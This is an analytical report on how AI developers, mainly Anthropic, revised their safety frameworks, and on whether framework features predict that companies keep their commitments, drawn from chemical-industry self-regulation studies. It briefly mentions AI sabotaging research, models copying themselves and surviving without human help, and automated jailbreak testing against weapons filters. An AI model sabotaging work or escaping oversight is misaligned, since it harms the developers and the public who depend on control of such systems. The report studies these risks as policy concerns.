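The economic theory of incomplete contracts, which Oliver Hart and others developed from the 1980s, leads to a similar conclusion. No contract can cover every future event, so when something unforeseen happens, the result depends on who has the right to decide. The parties can also renegotiate, which is often sensible, but each needs the other's consent. A safety framework has no second party, so the developer fills the gaps and changes the terms alone. A rule about who must approve changes may therefore bind a developer more than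 a more precise threshold would.

### Anthropic's revisions before 2026

Anthropic's policy is the best test of these arguments because it is the oldest and its changelog gives reasons for most changes. The October 2024 revision supports the view that precise terms go out of date. The 2023 policy had called for a sixfold safety margin, measured by how far the company scaled up training, between current models and a threshold. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy, it found that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish that margin, and that its techniques couldn't predict such margins with confidence. It replaced the number with a duty to make informal estimates.

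Anthropic also stopped treating early signs that a model could copy itself and survive without human help as an automatic trigger for stricter safeguards. It had set that trigger while it worked to understand the threats better, and later concluded that the ability, at the level it had first considered, didn't call for those safeguards.

In 2023, Anthropic also committed to defining the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. This was a clever way to handle uncertainty, because the company could put off the details but not indefinitely. On March 31, 2025, Anthropic recorded in its changelog that it had decided not to maintain the commitment. It explained that dangerous capabilities don't arrive in neat levels, so defining them level by level would add needless complexity. Instead, it would reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded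 its safeguards.

Anthropic released its first model under ASL-3 safeguards 52 days later. The explanation is plausible, and the same revision added a threshold for helping state weapons programs and gave more detail on safeguards for AI research. But a company can reconsider a list without defining anything. Anthropic could have addressed its own objection by promising to define the next threshold in each area of risk. In February 2026, it still described its higher safety levels as "largely undefined".

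The narrowing of the ASL-3 security standard on May 14, 2025, eight days before that release, is harder to defend as learning. In its version history, Anthropic calls the change "a minor revision" to a footnote. It argues that misuse was more likely through jailbreaks than theft, and that the main danger from AI that automates research is sabotage by the AI itself, which doesn't depend on stolen weights. Both arguments may be right, but Anthropic had clarified only seven months earlier which attackers the standard covered, and it cites no new evidence since then.

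### What version 3 removed and kept

Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, changed much more.

| Subject | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Overall promise | Not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards | To explain whether, and why, the benefits justify the risks |
| Higher safety levels | Safeguards for two levels beyond current capabilities, partly undefined | Plans for the next capability level only |
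| Protection of weights from state-level thieves | A future requirement | A recommendation for the whole industry |
| AI that can do an entry-level researcher's job | Requires a written case that Anthropic has mitigated the risk of misaligned models | No threshold at this level |
| Radiological and nuclear weapons | Covered | Not covered |
| ASL-3 protections | Required | Required for models that cross the weapons thresholds |

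The commitments that Anthropic kept or added regardless of competitors' behavior are mostly about procedure and disclosure: regular risk reports, a public roadmap of safety goals, channels for staff complaints, an outside check on procedure about once a year, and board approval of policy changes. Anthropic also promised a "significant effort" to match any competitor's better safeguard that it could adopt at similar or lower cost, though it would not necessarily delay its models to do so.

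According to GovAI, Anthropic's policy used to start from strict future safeguards, which the company could lower if competitors didn't match them. Since the rewrite, it starts from weaker safeguards, which Anthropic will strengthen if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. The second version of the policy had already widened the exception for competitors, so the promise to pause had depended on their behavior for more than a year before Anthropic dropped it.

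### Anthropic's reasons and the replies

Anthropic's first reason was that its thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a longer laboratory trial, but those results were also ambiguous, and more powerful models appear before such trials end. It also argued that governments had moved slowly on safety and that one company might be unable to meet the highest standards alone. It cited a RAND report that describes the strictest security level as "currently not possible".

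Only the first of these reasons is mainly about better knowledge of AI risk. The others are about the disadvantages of acting alone. Anthropic says it anticipated these in 2023, when it hoped governments would help by the time the higher levels mattered. That political forecast was wrong, and Anthropic could have made government help a prominent condition of its promise from the beginning.

It does deserve credit for rejecting definitions of the higher levels loose enough to make compliance easy. It decided that they would undermine the policy's purpose. Outsiders would have found that kind of retreat much harder to notice.

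Critics objected more to what people had believed about the old text than to the new one. In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter wrote that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company "to a mast". The commenter argued that a company hasn't committed to pausing if it can change the commitment at any time. Another wrote that people had expected Anthropic to adjust its safeguards, not to remove the if-then structure, and had made career decisions based on that expectation.

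Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, acknowledged in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that it had been easy to get the impression of a binding promise, but pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy. In the discussion, he added that he had expected fundamental changes to such a new kind of risk management, and had seen few specifics about who had promised what to whom. He is right that the text allowed revision, but that doesn't settle whether staff gave outsiders a misleading impression of it. Outsiders should rely on the amendment clause, not on employees' descriptions of how firm a policy is.

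Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic now promises to make a good argument for safety, but "They decide what is a good argument." He still thinks some of the softer commitments matter, particularly the risk reports, the roadmap and the points at which executives, the board or the Trust can block big advances.

GovAI's reviewers were rather negative about Anthropic's policy change at first, but became more positive. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they preferred an honest policy to a promise that the company wouldn't keep. But they thought Anthropic could have made more commitments, such as minimum staffing or spending on its safety goals, without waiting for competitors. They also worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

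Anthropic's record doesn't neatly fit either of the two general arguments. It carried out the ASL-3 safeguards, which it had described in detail and could implement "at reasonable costs", and it dropped promises about higher levels that were vaguer and potentially much more expensive. The largest revision therefore seems to have depended more on the expected cost of keeping the promises than on how precise they were.

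### Amendments since February

Anthropic amended version 3 four times in less than five months. Some changes tightened the policy, such as new powers for the Trust in April and a requirement in July to disclose redactions. Others loosened it. Version 3.0 promised the full risk reports to all staff with regular clearance, but version 3.4 guarantees only that at least 200 employees will get them. Anthropic said it made this change because the company was growing and some of the information had become too sensitive to share so widely.

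The most important amendment concerned the threshold for AI-accelerated research. On July 8, Anthropic decided that it would not count the threshold as crossed if AI progress were steady or slowing overall, even if progress were dramatically faster than it would have been without AI. The question had been open, and this decision made a crossing less likely. METR later found it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by July 15, although Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned against that view.

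The timing looks bad, but two things count in Anthropic's favor. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) has a section near the front on changes to the policy, including this one, so readers could see that the threshold had changed since the previous report. In November, Anthropic found that it had met the threshold even under the new wording.

In April, Anthropic had also clarified that it could still pause when the policy didn't require it. It did so in November, when it delayed its latest model. A company can therefore pause without precisely promising to, but outsiders couldn't have known in advance what would make Anthropic pause.

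Amodei writes that Anthropic hopes to "formalize" its recent voluntary steps over time. Trying a practice first lowers the risk of writing a precise rule that turns out to be mistaken, but the resulting rule may only require what the company already does.

### A roadmap of dated goals

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap is meant to be something between a promise and a private plan. It sets specific goals and target dates. Anthropic may change them, but it logs each change and keeps the old wording in a public archive. The company hopes that public goals will make departments cooperate on work that might otherwise lose out to other priorities (Anthropic, 2026). The first goals date from February 2026.

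| Goal | Target date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| An automated search for jailbreaks that does at least as well as all bug bounty participants | January 1, 2027 | Met on October 6, 2026 |
| An inventory and cost analysis for working under extreme security | May 15, 2026 | Postponed to September 30, then "broadly achieved" |
| Policy proposals for managing AI risk worldwide | July 1, 2026 | Anthropic considered it met as of July 8 |
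| Systematic checks that Claude's training and behavior fit its constitution | October 1, 2026 | Retired on October 19 |

The format worked best for the jailbreak goal, because Anthropic chose the comparison in advance. Its automated system and the bounty participants tried to get past three generations of filters on the same eight questions about biological weapons. The system matched or beat the best human attempt in all 24 combinations of filter and question, and it took one or two days, while the bounties had taken weeks or months. Anthropic ran and judged the comparison itself, but it published enough for an outsider to dispute the result.

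The postponed security goal is less clear-cut. Anthropic postponed it ten days before the deadline so that staff could work on more immediate security improvements. That is a sensible reason, and readers can check later whether Anthropic made those improvements, although it has redacted parts of the roadmap. In October, Anthropic acknowledged that it had not focused on the physical security controls in the original idea.

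Anthropic did worse on its goal about Claude's constitution, the document that describes how the company wants its models to behave. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) records a plan to "thoroughly red-team" the company's arguments that its models are aligned. Anthropic admits it did this less extensively than intended. It also stopped routinely running a new check of its training data, because the check had caught nothing that existing reviews missed.

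Dropping a check that finds nothing is a good example of learning. The incomplete red-teaming looks more like a missed target, and Anthropic retired that target 18 days after the deadline. The company had said it would strive not to weaken goals simply because it couldn't achieve them. It didn't explain why the red-teaming fell short, so readers can't tell whether it dropped this goal for that reason.

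A safeguard can also arrive on its fixed date and still come after the capability it was meant for. Anthropic expected to have achieved most of its goals by the time AI could dramatically accelerate research, which it considered plausible as soon as early 2027. It determined on November 10 that it had met its research threshold, but its goal of comprehensively monitoring its own AI development wasn't due until January 1.

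The archive is still worth copying. It lets a careful company set ambitious targets without pretending that none will change, and it lets outsiders count how many the company met, moved or abandoned. A company that sets goals only for show can easily keep such an archive for a year or two, so the roadmap will become better evidence as the record gets longer.

### Separating learning from retreat

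Six questions help determine whether a revision reflects learning or avoids an inconvenient duty. The table applies them to the 2025 security change and to version 3.0.

| Question | Sign of learning | Security standard, May 2025 | Version 3.0, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How near was the threshold? | Well ahead | Eight days before the first release under ASL-3 | Well ahead for some levels, close for AI research |
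| Did the change cut both ways? | Some duties became stricter | No | Yes, with weaker safeguard promises and more disclosure |
| Did the company give a reason? | New evidence | A reason, but no new evidence | Detailed reasons, some based on new evidence |
| How much notice did it give? | Weeks or months | None | None |
| Who approved the change? | Someone with no stake in the launch | Not stated in the changelog | Not stated in the changelog |
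| Did the old term still cover models in training? | Yes | No | No |

The security change does badly on almost every question. It was small and may have added little risk, but it weakened a requirement that was about to take effect.

Version 3.0 has a mixed result. Anthropic says it restructured the policy before reaching the higher levels, which seems fair for its most demanding security standards but less convincing for AI research. On February 10, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 fell short of the threshold for doing an entry-level researcher's job, but it was already finding it hard to rule out that a model had crossed it. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed both the threshold and the written case that crossing it would have required. The practical loss was probably modest, because Anthropic had just published a report on sabotage risk that covered similar ground and now discusses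 sabotage in its risk reports. But Anthropic had been exempt from making the written case only while it could argue that its models fell short, which was getting harder.

Some of the best reasons for revising a term will emerge close to a threshold, because developers learn most about a capability when their models are about to acquire it. A late revision therefore isn't always a retreat, and whether it loosens or tightens the policy matters as well as its timing. If developers are really responding to new evidence, some late revisions should make the policy stricter.

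A written reason is the easiest of these signs to fake, since any company can produce a paragraph. Notice and continued coverage of models already in training are much harder to fake, because they take away the immediate benefit of a retreat. A developer could add a clause like this one to its framework:

> A change that weakens a requirement applies only to models whose training begins at least 90 days after we publish the change. A change that strengthens a requirement applies immediately.

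Under this clause, a company could still correct a mistaken term, but it couldn't use the change to permit a launch planned for the following week. Anthropic's policy currently allows any change to take effect the day the company publishes it.

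## Whether the markers predict what companies do

If the markers work, companies whose frameworks have more of them should keep more of their promises. Testing this requires a long record of promises kept and broken, which AI developers don't yet have. Chemical companies and other polluters have such a record, although their promises were different.

### The 2023 White House commitments

The broadest check of AI companies' promises so far covers eight voluntary commitments that the Biden administration secured from 15 companies in 2023 and that Apple joined in 2024. These commitments are separate from safety frameworks and from the 2026 White House accord. They include testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting model weights and rewarding outsiders who report flaws.

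In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a program to detect insider threats. Two researchers separately answered every question for all 16 companies, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76% of the 480 answers, and the whole team settled the rest.

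Scores averaged 53% and ranged from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence, which doesn't prove that the company broke its promise. Companies have good reasons to keep quiet about security, and most of the commitments didn't require them to publish anything. The low average for rewarding reports of flaws, 34%, is stronger evidence of broken promises. A reward scheme works only if outsiders know about it, so companies have little reason to hide one.

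High scores can also mislead. Fourteen of the 16 companies scored 100% on labeling AI-generated audio and images, but eight of the 16 don't make audio or image models. Every company reported what its models can do, which is also good marketing. Neither result suggests that the commitments changed what companies do.

Eight of these companies also appear in SaferAI's ranking of safety frameworks, and the two rankings have a rank correlation of about 0.86 (1 would mean an identical order). This is weak evidence that the markers predict conduct, because both rankings are based on published documents, and Wang and colleagues counted safety frameworks among theirs. SaferAI also scored later texts, so the correlation can't show that a good framework leads to good conduct. Company size may explain much of the correlation, since a company with a large policy team can do well on both rankings. Members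 of the Frontier Model Forum, which include the biggest developers, averaged 74% on the White House commitments, compared with 41% for the other companies.

### The Summer 2026 index

The Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 index covers companies' conduct as well as their documents. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to June 3, 2026. Anthropic got the highest overall grade, a C+. On safety frameworks alone, Anthropic got a B−, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C− and xAI a D.

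The four companies with the best framework grades had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached danger thresholds. One reviewer thought Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

Only a company that has made a pledge can weaken it, so we can't conclude that better frameworks lead to more retreats. Four of the other five companies had no framework. The fifth, xAI, removed its numerical limits four weeks after the institute stopped collecting evidence. Nearly every company with a framework had therefore loosened something by July, so there is no stable group for comparison. The index also doesn't measure how often companies broke the rules in force at the time.

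Its findings on whistleblowing come closer to a test, because the reviewers looked at both written policies and what happened to staff. They found that the two didn't match at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba Cloud. Meta's written policy was reasonable, for example, but the company was enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. Anyone who counts a staff reporting channel as a marker should also look at how the company has treated people who spoke up.

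The grades depend heavily on the reviewers' judgment, since each could choose how to weight the indicators. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic AI risk, and that its panel includes prominent advocates who share its concerns. Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the approach penalizes companies that publish their model weights. Although the institute's reviewers did their own grading, the framework grades also aren't independent of SaferAI's scores, because the institute used SaferAI's indicators and evidence.

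WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026), which an NPR station republished in July, refers to the Summer 2026 index as a "new third-party review". The article and the index are therefore one piece of evidence that companies have weakened their commitments.

### Too few companies for a strong test

Even a complete and accurate record of AI companies' conduct wouldn't allow a strong statistical test yet. Suppose six of twelve companies had outside audits, and five of those six kept a costly promise, compared with two of the other six. If audits made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in favor of the audited companies about 12% of the time.

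Few companies have had a model cross a threshold that required an expensive response. If only four had, and the two with audits kept their promises while the two without broke theirs, that perfect split would occur by chance one time in six. The actual cases are also hard to interpret. For example, OpenAI's slowdown over Astra followed a security incident.

### Responsible Care, a program without sanctions

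US chemical makers launched a program called Responsible Care in 1989, five years after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Favorable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, and the public blamed chemical companies in general. Every member of the main trade association had to adopt six codes with more than 100 management practices on matters such as preventing pollution and planning for emergencies.

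Each member assessed its own progress every year and its chief executive signed the result, but nobody outside the company had to check it. The association's policy was to expel members that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so when King and Lenox studied the program in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, published in 2000. The codes also set no target levels for emissions, and a company could meet the duty to keep reducing waste by using less paper in its offices.

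King and Lenox used a federal database in which factories report their toxic releases. They followed 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996, weighted each chemical by its toxicity, and compared each facility with others of its size and type. Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to join the program. Members cut their emissions no faster than non-members. In some models, members improved more slowly, but that difference was no longer statistically significant once the models allowed for fixed differences between companies.

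Total toxic emissions from the industry fell by nearly half over the same period, and only the comparison with non-members shows that Responsible Care doesn't deserve the credit. Similarly, if AI developers' safeguards are better now than in 2023, that alone would not show that their frameworks worked, because the cause could also be customers, new laws or more dangerous models.

King later reported, in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that Responsible Care did raise chemical companies' stock prices by reducing public concern. In its first years, then, the program was close to purely reputational, at least on toxic emissions. It may have done more for worker safety or emergency planning, which the study didn't measure. King also reported that, after changes to the program, members became more likely to have management systems that reduce the toxic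 chemicals they generate.

### Expulsion and who joins

A program that never expels anyone appeals to companies that want its reputation without its duties. *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* (Lenox, 2003) summarizes Lenox and Jennifer Nash's comparison of four trade-association programs, which covered more than 4,000 US companies in chemicals, textiles, and pulp and paper. Heavier polluters were more likely to join at least one program, and cleaner companies were more likely to join another. The programs that avoided attracting polluters had a history of expelling members that didn't comply.

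This fits the theory of costly signals, since a company that expects to break the rules has more to lose by joining a program that enforces them. But there were only four programs, and they differed in other ways too, so Lenox presents expulsion as a likely but unproven explanation. The comparison also looks only at who joined, so it doesn't show whether members behaved better afterwards.

An AI developer can't be expelled from its own framework. The closest equivalent would be an industry body that required members to follow their frameworks and expelled those that didn't.

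### Audits

The most encouraging evidence for audits comes from ISO 14001, an international standard for how a company manages its effects on the environment. To get certified, a facility typically spends from $25,000 to more than $100,000 setting up a management system and having outsiders audit it, and it is then audited again every year.

Potoski and Prakash, in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (2005), studied 3,709 US facilities, 151 of them certified by the end of 2001. They first estimated which kinds of facility get certified, using factors such as past violations and inspections. They then compared how long certified and uncertified facilities were out of compliance with air pollution law in 2000 and 2001, and estimated that certification reduced this time by about 25 days a year.

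The reported averages for the two groups are much closer, at 11.4% of the time for certified facilities and 12.5% for the rest, a gap of about four days a year. Most of the estimated benefit therefore comes from correcting for which facilities join. The result held up in several other statistical models, but they all relied on the same facilities and had the same self-selection problem.

Audits may explain why the two programs had different results, since ISO 14001 had them and the early Responsible Care did not. Potoski and Prakash offer this as a conjecture, partly because managers and regulators told them that audits discouraged shirking. The comparison doesn't show that audits were the cause, because the programs differed in many other respects and the studies measured different outcomes, legal compliance for ISO 14001 and emissions for Responsible Care.

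Responsible Care later made outside certification mandatory, starting in 2005. This allowed a better test, because researchers could compare the same program with and without outside checks. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third‐Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, followed 821 chemical plants from 1996 to 2010 and found that certification had no discernible effect on emissions, on average. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, studied 1,136 facilities over the same years and found no significant effect on accidents.

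These results should lower confidence in audits as a marker, but they don't show that audits are useless, because an auditor can only enforce what a code requires. If the codes still required procedures rather than specific emissions cuts, a plant could pass its audit and pollute as much as before. An AI developer could likewise pass an audit of a framework that only requires it to write a risk assessment. An audit provision should therefore count for much more in a framework that requires specific responses than in a vague one, which is a reason not to score audits and specificity separately and add up the scores.

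### A regulator in the background

The US nuclear power industry also regulates itself, through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. King and Lenox cite research describing it as highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. Unlike the chemical association, the institute has the backing of a powerful regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can carry out its own inspections. The institute twice gave the commission its assessment of a member, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown.

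This is a single industry, and it also had the advantages of few companies and regulation that limited competition between them. But it suggests that private reviewers have more influence when they can report a bad finding to someone with the power to act on it. Potoski and Prakash also don't claim that ISO 14001 would work if the laws around it were weaker.

By that standard, METR's reviews of Anthropic resemble only half of the nuclear arrangement, because no US regulator has the nuclear commission's power to inspect an AI developer and shut down its work. The EU's AI Office comes closer to having that power.

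### What the older studies support

| Marker | Evidence from chemicals, ISO 14001 and nuclear power |
|---|---|
| Specific thresholds | Untested, since no study compared programs with and without numerical limits |
| Thresholds within reach | Untested |
| Required responses | More than 100 required practices didn't make Responsible Care's members improve faster |
| Named decision-makers | Chief executives' signatures weren't enough at Responsible Care, and no study tested a veto |
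| Outside verification | Mixed: better legal compliance under ISO 14001, but no clear effect when Responsible Care added it |
| Public determinations | Untested, since members and non-members reported emissions to the same public database |
| Consequences for breach | Some support from expulsions and from nuclear power, but no clean test |

The evidence that a marker predicts what companies do is strongest for consequences that an informed outsider can impose. King and Lenox reached the same view, but only as a hypothesis. These studies did not test most of the markers that outsiders can most easily check by reading a framework, such as specific thresholds.

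### How well the comparison carries over

Pollution is much easier to study than AI risk because thousands of factories release measurable amounts of it every year, while an AI catastrophe might happen once or never. A company could ignore its framework for years without causing one. King and Lenox measured routine emissions partly because accidents were too rare to judge a company by. AI researchers have no equivalent of routine emissions, so they would have to measure whether companies keep their promises and assume that keeping them lowers the risk.

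AI frameworks also change too quickly for a ten-year study. By the time researchers had enough data on one version of Anthropic's policy, for example, the company would probably have replaced it several times.

Another difference may work in AI's favor. The public didn't distinguish one chemical company from another, so a careless company could share the damage to its reputation with the rest of the industry. The few leading AI developers are famous, and journalists report on their individual promises, so a developer that breaks its framework should bear more of the damage itself. It also can't blame a trade association for the framework's wording.

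The Responsible Care result is probably most useful as a warning that outsiders who know nothing else about an AI framework shouldn't assume it is binding.

### A better test for AI developers

A study of AI developers would have a larger sample if it counted commitments instead of companies. Twelve frameworks might contain 20 checkable commitments each, or 240 in total, such as "we will publish a risk report every six months" or "outside testers will examine the model before release".

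Researchers would first save a copy of every framework on the same day, because companies can add markers to please scorers. They would also publish their analysis plan. One team would record which markers apply to each commitment, with company names removed where possible. It would also estimate how much each commitment would cost to keep and whether the company would probably have done the same thing anyway.

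A second team, which hadn't seen those ratings, would follow each commitment for two years and record whether the company kept it on time, kept it late, amended it before it was due, or broke it, or whether the evidence was inconclusive. Amendments need their own category because if researchers counted them as kept commitments, a company could get a perfect score by deleting every commitment it was about to break.

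The hardest problem is that outsiders notice breaches of precise commitments more often than breaches of vague ones. Suppose companies break 20% of both kinds, but outsiders detect 90% of the breaches of precise commitments and 10% of the breaches of vague ones. The study would find that companies break 18% of their precise commitments and only 2% of their vague ones, so precision would look like a sign of bad faith. To correct for this, an evaluator with access to internal records would need to check a random sample of both kinds. The evaluator and the researchers would have to agree beforehand on the minimum that counts as compliance with the vague commitments.

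Suppose that half of the 240 commitments have a certain marker, and that companies keep 85% of those and 70% of the rest. If every commitment were independent, the study's 95% confidence interval for the difference would be about 5 to 25 percentage points. But commitments from the same company will tend to be kept or broken together, because some companies are more careful than others. If the 240 commitments contain only as much information as 80 independent ones, the interval widens to between −3 and 33 points, so the results would be consistent with the marker making no difference.

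Comparing commitments within the same company would avoid much of this problem, because the company's size, wealth and culture would be the same for all of them. This only works for markers that differ between commitments, such as a specific threshold or a fixed deadline. Other markers, such as a safety officer with secure tenure, apply to the whole company, so researchers would still have only a dozen cases for those.

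Auditors could help with outside verification when they arrive in 2027. If a developer's contract covers only some of its commitments, researchers could compare how well it keeps each group before and after the audits begin. This would resemble the test that Responsible Care provided in 2005, but with a comparison inside each company. For it to work, companies would have to publish what their auditors are checking and let someone else check a sample of the other commitments.

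Most of the 240 commitments would be easy to keep, so the results would mostly reflect whether companies keep routine promises. The researchers should report the commitments that are hard to keep separately, even if there are only ten.
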